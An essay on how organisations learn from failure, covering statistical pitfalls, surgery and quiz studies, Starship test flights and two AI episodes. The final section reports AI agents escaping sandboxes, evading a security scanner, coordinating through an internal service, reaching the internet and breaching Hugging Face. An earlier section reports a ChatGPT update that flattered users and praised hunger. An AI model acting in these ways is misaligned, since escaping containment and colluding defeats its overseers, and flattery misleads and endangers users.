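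### Apparent learning in random data

Bennett and Snyder (2017) raised a more basic objection in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*. They noticed that statistical studies usually found that organisations learned from failure, while researchers who observed people at work found that such learning was rare. Anita Tucker and Amy Edmondson, for example, studied hospital nurses and concluded that hospitals were not learning from the problems their staff met every day. Bennett and Snyder suspected that the statistical method was partly responsible for this discrepancy. When they applied it to random data in which nobody could learn anything, the results still showed learning from failure.

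#### The induced slope

For example, a launch company's rockets might fail on every fourth attempt and never become more or less reliable.

| Attempt | Earlier successes | Earlier failures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | success |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | success |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | success |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | failure |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | success |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | success |
| 7 | 5 | 1 | success |
| 8 | 6 | 1 | failure |

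A researcher who wants to compare the two kinds of experience fits this equation to the table:

chance of failure = *a* + *b* × (earlier successes) + *c* × (earlier failures)

In attempts 1 to 4, the company has no earlier failures. The failure in this group has to come last, when the company has the most successes behind it, because any later attempt has one more earlier failure and so belongs to the next group. The failure in attempts 5 to 8 comes last for the same reason. Within each group, the risk therefore seems to rise with every success, and the best-fitting line has a slope of *b* = 0.3.

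Between attempts 4 and 5, the number of earlier successes stays at three, but the result changes from failure back to success. Only the count of earlier failures has changed, so in the equation, the improvement can only come from that failure. The best fit gives *c* = −0.9. The researcher would conclude that each success raises the risk of failure by 30 percentage points and each failure lowers it by 90, even though the company never changed. Over a full cycle, the estimated effects of three successes and one failure cancel out.

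The failures in this example are evenly spaced only to keep the arithmetic simple. When they come at random, the groups differ in length, but every group except perhaps the last still ends with a failure. Bennett and Snyder call the result the induced slope. In one of their random data sets, 1,000 attempts each had a 1% chance of failure, and six failed. Under the usual method, each earlier failure appeared to lower the risk by 3.1 percentage points, about three times the entire risk. This estimate was statistically significant by the usual standard.

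#### The random walk

Tests of significance are unreliable here because the method uses running totals. If 1% of attempts fail at random, the number of failures will typically differ from the expected number by about one after 100 attempts and by about ten after 10,000. An unlucky streak stays in the total, and later streaks add to it or partly cancel it, so the total can drift further from its expected path in what statisticians call a random walk.

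The standard test assumes that the effects of such chance events die away. If they do, and there is no real effect, a result will pass the test by luck only 5% of the time. The 5% figure no longer holds when the equation contains a random walk, and in Bennett and Snyder's random data, results passed about half the time. They compare this to using a Celsius chart to decide whether water measured in Fahrenheit is boiling.

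### Liver transplants

To avoid both problems, Bennett and Snyder proposed counting only failures, and only over a fixed number of recent attempts. They first tested this method on random data and correctly found no learning. They then made up data in which each failure among the last five attempts lowered the risk by one percentage point, and the method recovered that figure.

They applied both methods to American liver transplants, counting a transplant as a failure if the patient died on the day of the operation or the day after. They tested the old method on 41,704 operations at centres whose full history they had. With this method, each earlier death at a centre appeared to reduce the risk to later patients by 0.17 percentage points. When they replaced the real outcomes with random ones, the apparent reduction was 0.35 points, about twice as large.

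Bennett and Snyder applied the new method to 111,619 transplants performed between 1989 and 2011. If a patient had died at a centre's previous transplant, the next patient's risk of dying within a day was 0.74 percentage points higher, an increase of roughly two thirds over the usual risk of about 1.1%. The true increase could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to about 1.5 percentage points. Deaths further back in the last ten transplants generally had no association with the next result. A death at the previous transplant had no statistically significant effect on whether the next patient survived a month or a year.

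This is evidence against quick learning from a death, but it doesn't show that one death caused the next. For example, two patients in a row might have died because the centre was short of staff that week. The data identify centres but not individual surgeons, so they cannot show whether KC's pattern, in which colleagues improve and the surgeon does worse, also occurs in transplants.

The new method compares operations that come soon after a death with operations that do not. If a centre learned something from a death and applied it for the next ten years, most of the benefit would fall outside that early period. Madsen and Desai claimed that lessons from failure last for years, and the method is least able to detect such lasting effects.

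#### What the objection does to the earlier studies

Bennett and Snyder do not claim that organisations never learn from failure. They also do not claim to have refuted the earlier studies, which used controls and adjustments that may have reduced the problems. They did not rerun the launch data.

Still, their objection weakens the launch study. Madsen and Desai counted both successes and failures, and the induced slope would bias their results in the direction they reported. Their model gave older launches less weight instead of using simple running totals, which should at least reduce the random-walk problem. The best way to measure the remaining bias would be to apply their model to launches with random outcomes and see how much learning appears.

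The induced slope cannot explain why surgeons did worse after their own failures, because it makes failures look helpful. If it affected the surgery study at all, it probably made the harm look smaller than it was. The finding about colleagues' failures is less secure, because it was only weakly significant even by the standard test, which may be too lenient here.

A later study supports the idea that failure can do short-term harm. *The effect of failure on performance over time* (Avgerinos, Gokpinar and Fragkos, 2020) found that recent failures worsened the results of heart operations, but less so when the members of the surgical team knew one another well. The paper suggested that hospitals could use this finding when deciding who should work together after a failure.

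### Quizzes

In surgery and rocketry, a failure may provide more or less information than a success, and its cause may be unclear. Psychologists can remove this difference in information by asking questions with only two possible answers, because "correct" and "incorrect" both reveal the right one. Someone who guessed gets one bit of information either way, whereas the failure of a trusted system provides more information than its success.

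Lauren Eskreis-Winkler and Ayelet Fishbach used such questions in *Not Learning From Failure* (2019), which reports five studies with 1,674 participants. In one experiment, which they described in Education Week (2021), more than 300 telemarketers took a quiz about customer service. One question asked whether American companies spend $60 billion or $90 billion a year on it. The telemarketers learned from their correct guesses but not from their wrong ones.

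Across the five studies, people learned less from being told they were wrong than from being told they were right, even when they could earn money by learning. They also remembered fewer of their own answers after being told they were wrong. But when they saw somebody else's answers, they learned as much from failures as from successes. Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach concluded that failure threatens people's view of themselves, so they stop paying attention. The surgeons in KC's study showed a similar difference between their own failures and other people's, although attribution theory explains it differently.

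#### A problem with the scoring

Many of these experiments used the script task. Participants see two symbols from an invented language and guess which one means an animal. The experimenters tell them they are right or wrong, and later ask a reversed question, such as which symbol means a non-living object.

*Commentary on Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2019)* points out that people can appear to learn from success in this task without learning anything. Someone who ignores the feedback and sticks to their first guess will choose the other symbol for the object. That answer is correct after success feedback and wrong after failure feedback. If 40% of people in both groups learn the right answer and 80% of the rest stick to their first guess, 88% of the success group will answer correctly, compared with 52% of the failure group, although both groups learned equally well. In an online experiment,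 the same gap appeared when participants had received no feedback.

*Reply to "A Tendency to Answer Consistently Can Generate Apparent Failures"* accepts that consistency explains the results of some versions of the task, but not those of the original version. The dispute leaves the size of the effect uncertain. Measuring it requires a test on which a person who learned nothing would score the same after either kind of feedback.

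#### When the gap closes

In *Failure to Learn From Failure is Mitigated by Loss-Framing* (2021), Keith, Horvath and colleagues repeated the script task in two experiments with 260 people each. They reproduced the original gap, then tried to eliminate it.

In the first experiment, participants could earn between 50 cents and two dollars, depending on their answers in the final test. Half were told that they would gain 50 cents for each right answer, and the other half that they started with two dollars and would lose 50 cents for each wrong one. The payments were identical, but the gap in learning between success and failure feedback was large in the first group and too small to be statistically significant in the second. This was partly because people who had received success feedback seem to have done worse when they faced a loss. Overall, the prospect of a loss did not significantly improve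 learning.

In their other experiment, half of the participants also saw the correct answer after each guess. The gap was again smaller for them, but the difference between the two halves could have been chance, so this is only weak evidence that showing people the right answer solves the problem. That possibility still matters because somebody who hears "correct" can simply remember what they did, while somebody who only hears "incorrect" has to work out what would have been correct. Accident investigators do this work for everyone else when they publish a cause.

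Fishbach (2026) reviewed this research in *Learning from Failure Is Like Learning from Unsolicited Advice* and distinguished this intellectual difficulty from the emotional one. A game with three boxes isolates the intellectual difficulty, because players make the important choice before they have failed at anything. One box contains a gain of 80 cents, one a gain of 20 cents and one a loss of 20 cents. Players can ask where the small gain is or where the loss is. A player who knows where the loss is can avoid it and win 50 cents on average. A player who knows where the small gain is does best by choosing between the other two boxes, which wins 30 cents on average. About a third of players still preferred to know where the small gain was.

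Fishbach also reviewed evidence that people who try to answer a question before seeing the answer learn more than people who see the question and answer together, even if their first attempt was wrong. By her account, people learn less from failure than from success, but more than from instruction alone. Quiz results may not apply to engineers, because experts avoid information about failure less than other people do, and sometimes prefer it. Quiz participants also respond within seconds, while the engineers who investigated the Comet spent months on one failure.

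### Trying again

Most people overestimate how much people learn from failure. *The exaggerated benefits of failure* (2024), by Eskreis-Winkler and colleagues, which Fishbach cites, found that people are too optimistic about what happens after a setback. For example, they overestimate how likely others are to look after their health following a medical crisis or to raise their grades after failing an exam. An organisation that shares this optimism may assume that people will learn from a failure without any organised effort.

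In *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (2019), Yian Yin and colleagues looked for what set apart people who succeed after several failures. They studied scientists applying for grants, founders of companies and terrorist groups planning attacks. Those who eventually succeeded performed about as well on their first attempts as those who never did, but were already ahead by their second failure. The same pattern appeared when the researchers compared the first failure with the one halfway through the series, or with the second-to-last.

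In their mathematical model, the difference depends on how much of the earlier work people keep. Some people revise the parts that need it and reuse the rest, so each attempt is quicker and better than the last. Others discard too much and keep starting again, and their later attempts are no better than their early ones. A small difference in how much people reuse can determine whether they improve steadily or not at all. On this view, the number of failures matters less than what people keep from each attempt, including the parts that worked.

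Yin and colleagues sorted people by how their attempts ended, so the comparison cannot show that reusing earlier work caused success. Talent or money might explain some of the difference. But both groups failed many times and still diverged early, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that failure is useful in itself.

### Opportunity, motivation and ability

*Opportunity, motivation and ability to learn from failures and errors* (Dahlin, Chuang and Roulet, 2018) reviews research on individuals, teams and organisations, and groups the conditions for learning under the three headings in its title. It defines learning more strictly than most experiments do, requiring people to identify a failure, analyse its causes, and find and apply a solution that prevents similar failures.

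Punishment reduces people's willingness to learn from failure. Edmondson, whom Bennett and Snyder quote, asked executives how many failures in their organisations deserved blame. They usually said 2% to 5%, but said that 70% to 90% were treated as blameworthy. As a result, she wrote, many failures go unreported. Participants in the quizzes could not hide a failure from the experimenter, but they could still ignore it.

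The opportunity to learn consists of information and the time to use it. The review describes trainee doctors who reduced their errors more when they were free to plan their own work, because they had time to reflect on what had gone wrong. Desai and Madsen (2022), in *Take Your Time*, studied rocket launches from 1957 to 2017 and found that organisations generally learned more when they launched in quick succession. But they benefited from a slower pace after a recent failure, or when the work was new or complex.

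Even an organisation with plenty of time may have misleading information. Dahlin and colleagues call it a spurious success when people do something wrong and the outcome is still good, as on the Shuttle flights that returned with damaged O-rings. In a spurious failure, people do everything right and the outcome is bad.

Suppose that surgeons make a serious mistake in 10% of operations, and that 6% of patients die after a mistake and 2% without one. Only a quarter of deaths would then follow a mistake, so a surgeon who changed technique after every death would usually be abandoning a sound method. And 94% of the operations with a mistake would look like successes. To find the mistakes, somebody would have to examine how the surgeons worked, including when the patient survived.

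Dahlin and colleagues think such noise helps explain why some industries have improved much more than others. The risk of dying in a car accident fell by half over 25 years, and the risk of train accidents fell by 70%, while published estimates of the risk of dying from a hospital error rose by 350%. Part of that rise came from new definitions and better counting, and other researchers dispute the figures. Dahlin and colleagues conclude only that hospitals have improved little or not at all. Cars and trains also became safer for reasons other than learning from accidents, so the comparison is at best weak evidence for their explanation.

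Ability means having the skill and knowledge to change in response to a failure. The review cites the surgeons in KC's study as people who improved after their own failures, but the study's main result was the reverse. The review is right that colleagues' failures seemed to help surgeons learn from their own failures. Surgeons' own successes helped too, perhaps because someone who knows how an operation normally goes can more easily see where one went wrong.

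In *Giving up learning from failures*, Lee and Park (2024) used the records of 307 heart surgeons in California from 2003 to 2018 and found that surgeons learned from their failures up to a point and then stopped. Their analysis also relied on accumulated failures, so Bennett and Snyder's warning is relevant to this result. Carnegie Mellon University, where some of the research took place, reports that surgeons with a higher perceived ability to learn could have more failures before they reached that point.

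## Learning by trial: Starship and the ChatGPT update of April 2025

Unlike a surgeon, a rocket company can accept some losses in order to learn faster, as long as nobody is on board. SpaceX, which Elon Musk founded in 2002, lost its first three rockets, all of them small Falcon 1s. In March 2006 a corroded nut let fuel leak out and catch fire. In March 2007 sloshing propellant sent the upper stage spinning out of control. In August 2008 the first stage hit the second just after they separated, because a new engine kept pushing briefly after it shut down. Engineers had barely noticed this push on the ground, where air pressure masked it. They lengthened the pause before separation, and the fourth Falcon 1 reached orbit on 28 September 2008, eight weeks after the third failure.

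Learning in this way depends on four conditions. The Falcon 1 met all of them, though the last only just:

- The failure is survivable. The rockets carried no crew and took off from a remote Pacific island.
- The failure is visible. Nobody could mistake a lost rocket for a successful launch.
- The failure is diagnosable. Flight data pointed to a specific fault each time.
- Another attempt follows. Musk had set aside money for three launches and had to scrape together a fourth.

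### Starship flight by flight

SpaceX's Starship is 124 metres tall and has two stages, a booster with 33 engines and an upper stage called the ship. SpaceX wants to reuse both, so it tries to bring each back to the launch tower, where mechanical arms catch it. Between April 2023 and November 2026 the company launched Starship 15 times. The causes in the table come mostly from investigations that SpaceX led and the FAA oversaw.

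| Flight | What failed | Cause found | Change made | Did the fault return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Apr 2023 | Booster lost engines and steering; pad wrecked | Several, including leaks and fires | 63 corrective actions, including a stronger pad | Pad damage on that scale, no; leaks and fires, yes |
| 2, Nov 2023 | Both stages | Blocked oxygen filters (booster); oxygen leak and fire (ship) | Better filters | Blocked filters, on Flight 3 |
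| 3, Mar 2024 | Both stages | Blocked filters (booster); clogged steering valves (ship) | More filtering; extra thrusters | No |
| 4, Jun 2024 | Ship's flap burned, but it landed | Heat got in at the hinge | Stronger heat shield | Yes, on Flight 5; slight on Flight 6 |
| 6, Nov 2024 | Booster catch called off | Liftoff had damaged the tower | Protected sensors | No |
| 7, Jan 2025 | Ship | Strong vibration, then leaks and fire | 11 corrective actions | Flight 8 failed at a similar point |
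| 8, Mar 2025 | Ship | Engine part failed; propellants mixed and ignited | Tighter joints; nitrogen to clear leaks | No |
| 9, May 2025 | Both stages | Part in fuel tank failed (ship); steep descent burst a fuel line (booster) | New part; gentler descent | No |
| Ground test, Jun 2025 | Ship exploded on its stand | Damaged nitrogen tank | Lower pressure; covers; inspections | Not in flight |
| 12, May 2026 | Booster engines did not relight | Heat damage at separation; wrong alarm settings | Four corrective actions | Partly, on Flight 13 |
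| 13, Jul 2026 | Booster's landing engines | Unclear | Unclear | Some engines quit on Flight 14, but the booster landed gently in the sea |
| 14, Sep 2026 | One ship engine stopped early | Unclear | Unclear | Not on Flight 15 |
| 15, Nov 2026 | Booster ran low on fuel and missed its catch | Slightly weak engines, according to Musk | Earlier engine cutoff planned | No later flight yet |

Flights 5, 10 and 11 had no major failure.

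SpaceX did not always fix a fault on the first attempt. After Flight 2, it traced the loss of the booster to blocked filters in the liquid oxygen supply and improved the filters, according to Sumability's *SpaceX Identifies Causes of Recent Booster and Starship Anomalies*. It blamed blocked filters again after Flight 3.

The losses of Flights 7 and 8 are harder to interpret. SpaceX attributed the loss of Flight 7 to vibration "several times stronger in flight than had been seen during testing", in a statement quoted in Fox 26 Houston's *FAA closes investigation of January SpaceX Starship explosion*. The vibration strained the propulsion system, and propellant leaked faster than the vents could clear it. SatNews (2025) reported that engineers fired the next ship's engines on a stand for 60 seconds to recreate the problem, using several thrust levels and three fuel-line arrangements. The FAA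 verified that all 11 corrective actions were in place before Flight 8, according to Florida Media Now's *FAA Ends Mishap Investigations for New Glenn and Starship Flight 7* (2025).

Flight 8 then failed at about the same time after launch. AIAA's *SpaceX Says Engine Hardware Failure Caused Starship Flight 8 Mishap* (2025) notes that SpaceX found a different root cause. According to a company statement copied in ORAC's *SpaceX flight testing in South Texas* (2025), the investigation included more than 100 long engine firings. Both diagnoses may be right, but SpaceX has not published the full flight data, so outsiders cannot rule out that the first repair fixed only part of the problem.

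The diagnosis of the ship's failure on Flight 9 is better supported. SpaceX traced the failure to a gas diffuser, which helps keep the fuel tank under pressure. Engineers reproduced the failure on the ground, and the redesigned part passed tests simulating ten times its expected service life, according to *SpaceX completes investigation into recent Starship failures* (Dinner, 2025).

On the same flight, SpaceX deliberately brought the booster down at a steeper angle to find its limits, and it exploded about a kilometre above the sea. This was close to a "test to failure", the phrase that Scientific American's *SpaceX’s Ninth Starship Test Flight Delivers Mixed Results* uses for the company's general approach. The loss of the ship, by contrast, also deprived SpaceX of the data it had wanted about re-entry. Flights 7 and 8 had already ended within about ten minutes of launch. So no ship made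 a controlled re-entry between November 2024 and August 2025. Because an early failure hides any faults that would have appeared later, SpaceX learned little from flight in that period about the heat shield it was trying to perfect.

#### Did SpaceX learn?

By the usual count, ten of Starship's 15 flights succeeded. That count depends heavily on each flight's goals, which SpaceX sets itself and could set low. SpaceX called Flight 1 a success because the main goal was to clear the launch pad, but most people count it as a failure. Flight 3 usually counts as a success, although both stages broke up.

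The order of Starship's failures suggests that SpaceX was learning. SpaceX has flown three versions of the rocket. The first version failed on its first two flights and succeeded on the next four. The second failed on its first three and succeeded on the next two. The third has not failed in four flights, though it has lost boosters. If the failures within each version had fallen at random, the chance of them all coming before the successes would have been 1 in 150. However, anyone who searches a short record for patterns will probably find one, and the later flights did not all attempt the same things.

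The sequence also shows that a good flight record is a poor guide to how a rocket will perform after a redesign. Four flights in a row had reached their planned trajectory before SpaceX introduced the second version of Starship, and the company lost the next three ships.

The boosters of Starship's third version got further through their return with each flight from Flight 12 to Flight 14. On Flight 12, heat from the ship's engines damaged the booster at separation and pushed it into an unexpected position, according to The Spokesman-Review's *SpaceX clears Starship mishap probe before next test flight this week*. On Flight 13, the booster turned back successfully, but only 5 of 13 engines fired for landing, according to Payload's *Starship Sticks the Water Landing on Flight 13*. According to the National Space Society, reports of the engine count differed, but the flight narrowed the problem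 to the final landing burn.

Flight 15's booster ran into trouble earlier in its return, while turning back, and missed its catch for another reason. SpaceX first cited a guidance issue, according to *SpaceX says Starship Flight 15 booster aborted 'chopsticks' catch*. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Starship Catch Brings First Upper-Stage Recovery* then reported that a low-fuel alarm had ended the turn early and left the booster out of position. The next day Musk blamed slightly weak engines, in a post quoted in Hot Air's *Here's Why the Flight 15 Booster Catch Was Abandoned* (2026). The three explanations fit together as a chain of causes, but only the one about the engines suggests what to repair.

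One serious objection to learning by trial is that a company can keep improving a design that will never do what it needs. Dan Rasky, who studied heat shields at NASA for nearly four decades, calls Starship's current one "a dead-end for all missions that require full and rapid reusability" (Lapointe, 2026, *Starship's Heat Shield Looked Great After Flight 13*). A ship can survive re-entry on every flight and still need months of repairs, as the Space Shuttle did. On Flight 15 SpaceX caught a ship for the first time, after 14 orbits, so its engineers can now examine one that has not landed in the sea, but they will learn more about Rasky's objection by flying it again.

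### Debris and delayed flights

SpaceX can afford to lose a ship, but other people bear some of the risk. Debris from Flight 7 damaged a vehicle in the Turks and Caicos Islands. The FAA held aircraft away from the falling debris, and several asked to divert because they were running low on fuel, according to Wccftech's *FAA Confirms SpaceX Starship Flight 7 Mishap Investigation*. Flight 8 led to ground stops at four Florida airports, according to Australian Aviation's *Raptor engine failure caused Starship explosion*.

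Aaron Boley, a professor at the University of British Columbia, told ProPublica that as little as 300 grams of debris could destroy an aircraft. Starship's debris has included intact tanks. The launches have also destroyed the nests of vulnerable shorebirds, according to a conservation group's report cited in Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's Starship rocket loses control on its 9th launch* (2025).

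The FAA responded by closing more airspace. For Flight 9, it enlarged the hazard area and moved the launch outside peak travel times, according to PBS's *SpaceX Starship rocket tumbles out of control after launch*. These precautions reduce the danger but delay more travellers. OKDiario's *SpaceX’s Raptor 3 was meant to fix Starship’s reliability problem* cites an official estimate that the larger hazard areas for new Starship routes could affect more than 13,000 commercial flights a year. Flight 12 caused little disruption, with six departures delayed and five aircraft held in the air.

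No aircraft has been hit, but this record is almost no evidence of how great the danger is. Only Flights 7 and 8 broke up near busy routes over the Caribbean. Two breakups without a collision are compatible with a 78% chance of a collision each time, by the calculation behind the rule of three. The real chance is far lower, but the FAA can know this only from calculations of where debris would fall and where aircraft would be. American rules limit the chance of dangerous debris hitting an aircraft to one in a million per launch. SpaceX therefore has to rely on analysis to protect other people, even though it can learn how to build a rocket by trial.

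The FAA also allows for failures that a company plans. The Space Review reported that the agency did not require an investigation of Flight 9's booster, because SpaceX had obtained an exception for certain kinds of damage during tests. This makes sense when the failure stays within the area set aside for it, but a plan to lose one part of a rocket does not make the loss of another part harmless.

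### The Space Launch System

NASA developed its own Moon rocket, the Space Launch System, mostly through analysis and ground tests. Its engineers reused the Shuttle's main engines and lengthened its boosters. They stressed a fuel tank until it burst, and in 2021 they fired the complete first stage on a stand. The first firing stopped after about a minute, but the second, two months later, ran for the full eight minutes.

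| | Space Launch System | Starship |
|---|---|---|
| Beginning | Congress ordered it in 2010 | Musk presented an early design in 2016 |
| First launch | November 2022 | April 2023 |
| First reached orbit | 1st launch | 14th launch, September 2026 |
| Launches by mid-November 2026 | 2 | 15 |
| Failed launches | 0 | 5 |
| Development spending | about $24 billion by the first launch | over $15 billion by July 2026 |
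| People carried | 4, around the Moon | none |
| Reuse | none | 2 boosters flown twice; 1 ship caught |

The Space Launch System worked on its first flight, but that flight came about six years later than Congress had wanted. Starship took roughly ten years from its first public design to orbit, so learning by trial was not clearly faster. Starship has cost less so far, although the totals cover different things and SpaceX has not finished developing it. It still has to transfer fuel between ships in orbit before it can take anyone to the Moon. In 2025 a member of NASA's safety advisory panel called the schedule for this "significantly challenged" (Cardenas and Donaldson, *SpaceX launches Starship megarocket on successful test flight*, 2025). NASA now plans a docking trial in 2027 and a landing as early as 2028, using either Starship or a rival lander (KIOS, *SpaceX launches its biggest,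 most beefed-up Starship yet on a test flight*, 2026).

NASA had little choice about its method once it had chosen its rocket. In 2022 its inspector general estimated that each of the first four launches would cost $4.1 billion, including the crew capsule and ground systems. The agency builds so few rockets that a failure would have meant waiting years for another attempt. But the method also added to the cost, because a rocket that must never fail takes a long time to build and check.

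The first flight also revealed a problem that analysis had missed. When the empty Orion capsule returned from the Moon in 2022, inspectors found that charred material had broken away from its heat shield in more than 100 places. Although the capsule had returned safely, NASA investigated the damage as thoroughly as most organisations investigate a failure, and took about two years to establish that gas building up inside the material had caused it. NASA kept the same type of shield for the next flight but changed the re-entry path to suit it. Because the rocket flew so rarely, the first crew to fly in Orion also made the first flight along the new path.

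### Iterative deployment

OpenAI also learns by trial, through a practice it calls iterative deployment. It releases AI systems in stages, watches how people use them, and corrects problems in later versions. In March 2025, the company explained that it had once expected very capable AI to arrive in a single leap, which made it cautious about releasing even its early language model GPT-2. It now expected a continuous series of improving systems, and reasoned that the best way to make the next one safe was to learn from the current one.

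The statistical argument for this approach is good, because the public sends a model far more queries than any evaluation includes and uses it in ways its developers did not foresee. The argument depends on developers having time to correct each failure, and critics doubt they will have that time with the most powerful future systems.

Seven weeks after OpenAI published that explanation, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites an example from Bloomberg in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT replied by praising hunger.

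OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed ChatGPT's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the earlier model, which took about 24 hours. It published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and a longer one on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). On his blog, the programmer Simon Willison, who had found the first explanation thin, compared the second to a good report on a computer outage (Willison, 2025).

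#### How the model learned to flatter

During training, OpenAI has the model write answers, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI concluded that its changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

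A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that an answer's score is

(1 − *w*) × main reward + *w* × user feedback

where *w* is the weight given to feedback. A frank answer earns 1.0 on the main reward and 0.5 from users, and a flattering answer earns 0.6 and 0.9. The frank answer scores higher as long as *w* is below 0.5. If one change raises *w* from 0 to 0.3, the model stays frank, and the same is true of a second change of the same size. Together they raise *w* to 0.6, and the flattering answer wins.

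OpenAI had tested its changes separately before combining them, and each had looked beneficial. It said that the changes "may have played a part" in the failure, but did not establish how much each contributed. Restoring the old model removed all the changes at once, so OpenAI could stop the failure without knowing exactly what had caused it.

#### Why the tests missed it

Before the release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, in which the model answers prepared questions, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly worried about its tone and style. None of the evaluations OpenAI required before release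 tested for sycophancy. The company gave the evaluation and A/B test results more weight than the testers' unease and released the update.

Those user reactions were poor evidence because flattery pleases users. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then used their approval to check the result, so a more flattering model would probably do well on that test. The testers' judgement was vaguer, but they were looking for something other than their own enjoyment of the conversation.

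Thiokol's engineers had faced a similar demand for numbers the night before Challenger's launch. OpenAI drew the right lesson when it promised to block releases based on qualitative signals, even if other measurements looked good. This will sometimes delay a good model, because experts' hunches can be wrong too.

#### What changed

OpenAI also promised to:

- add sycophancy evaluations to its release process
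- treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as possible reasons to stop a release
- give more weight to hands-on testing
- let some volunteers try certain models before release
- improve its evaluations and A/B tests
- announce even small updates and explain their known limitations

There is some evidence of improvement. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported a sycophancy score of 0.052 for the main model, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o (lower is better). Its early measurements of real conversations showed that sycophancy had fallen by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. The company had therefore started to measure the problem, but these are its own figures, and they do not show which of the promised changes helped or whether users were better off.

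Users' complaints helped expose ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025, but a few months later many users did not want GPT-5 to replace the more flattering GPT-4o. Some protested that they had lost a warmer companion and asked for it back. OpenAI quickly restored GPT-4o for paying customers and did not remove it from ChatGPT until February 2026.

### Harms that build up slowly

The April update easily satisfied two of the four conditions. OpenAI and its users noticed the problem within days, and the company could restore the old version in about a day and try again, whereas SpaceX needs months to build and launch another rocket. But the problem was easy to notice partly because it was extreme. If the update had made ChatGPT only slightly more flattering, the scores might have risen and few people would have complained.

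In experiments that Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in October 2025, people who discussed personal conflicts with a flattering AI model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. Yet they rated its answers as better and trusted it more. A person in that position has no reason to press thumbs down, and OpenAI cannot see the harm that may appear weeks later in the person's marriage or finances.

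More serious harms are also hard to trace. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* discusses press accounts of people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced, and says that this pattern predated the update, which made it much worse. Its writer wanted to know how often this happened. A newspaper article about such users prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), which summarizes the episode and OpenAI's response. Individual stories can show that a harm is possible, but not how often it occurs or whether a particular update caused it.

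In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. With 800 million users, that would be 560,000 people a week. Many of them would have been ill anyway. Suppose an update raised the rate by a tenth, to 0.077%. That would mean 56,000 more people each week, but a small A/B test would almost certainly miss the increase. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* from a small starting rate *p*, at the usual 5% level of significance, each group needs about

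16*p*/*d*² = 16 × 0.0007/0.00007² ≈ 2.3 million users

OpenAI has enough users to run such a test, which is an advantage of wide deployment. But it would have to look for the right signs, and a test group that large would expose many people to harm before the result was clear.

The person who suffers the harm may also not survive it. Withdrawing a model does not undo a decision that somebody made on its advice. ChatGPT's users had not agreed to take part in a trial, and neither had the airline passengers who had to wait for Starship's debris to fall. OpenAI admitted that it had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

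A longer test could help. OpenAI could keep a randomly chosen group of users on an old model for several months and compare their outcomes with those of users who received the new one. But it had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the model's first year, about one every ten weeks. If a harm takes six months to develop, a typical user will have talked to at least three versions by then, and OpenAI may not be able to tell which one to withdraw even if it identifies the harm correctly.

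## The Hugging Face breach of 2026 and what AI companies learned

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to take actions, often over many steps, without a person approving each one. OpenAI took nine days to connect the break-in with its own agents, and by then Hugging Face had stopped the attack and announced it. By comparison, when an update made ChatGPT flatter its users in 2025, OpenAI noticed within two days.

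The delay is harder to excuse because OpenAI had been receiving warning signs since May. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed several of them or failed to act.

### The warnings

One warning came from a model that OpenAI had designed to work alone for very long periods and that had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened when a limited group of employees used it. On one task, the model was told to post its results only on the company's internal messaging system, but the rules of the public benchmark it was working on called for posting them on a public website. Where earlier models had given up, this one spent an hour finding a gap in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and posted the results publicly.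 On another task, it got around a security scanner that had blocked it and wrote openly that it was doing so.

OpenAI paused the model's internal use. It turned these failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions and can stop it. It then restored limited access and reported several weeks without any serious circumvention of the safeguards. The post is dated 20 July, the day OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack.

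The failure-free record from those quiet weeks covered one closely watched use of one model. Agents in training and evaluations had much less supervision. OpenAI acknowledged in its August 2026 technical report that it had mostly monitored the reasoning of models its staff used for coding, rather than models in research runs.

The trouble started on 8 May, when OpenAI unintentionally set an agent an impossible training task. The task required documents that the agent could not open because it had no internet access. The agent kept trying, and tried unsuccessfully to get out through an internal service that supplied agents with software. On 12 May another agent left a note on this service asking whether anyone had a missing file. Other agents found the note and added their own, turning the service into a message board. By 26 May agents had used the service to reach the internet, and at about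 that time an internal team saw some of what they were doing.

Agents had also begun editing a public wiki, and SiliconANGLE dates their first successful edit to 24 May. A moderator spotted them in June and began deleting their pages, and the agents put up backups. On 21 June someone on OpenAI's network started browsing the site, and the next day the editing stopped. OpenAI later said it had historically treated misalignment, meaning behaviour that a model's developers did not want, "largely as a research question". It had therefore reported such behaviour in research publications rather than handling it as a security breach.

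On 26 June, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation took administrator control of the software service. The next day, a monitoring alert led staff to the evaluation, and they saw that agents were using the service as a message board and as a way into the surrounding network. The on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents' activity continued until it overloaded the service late on 4 July.

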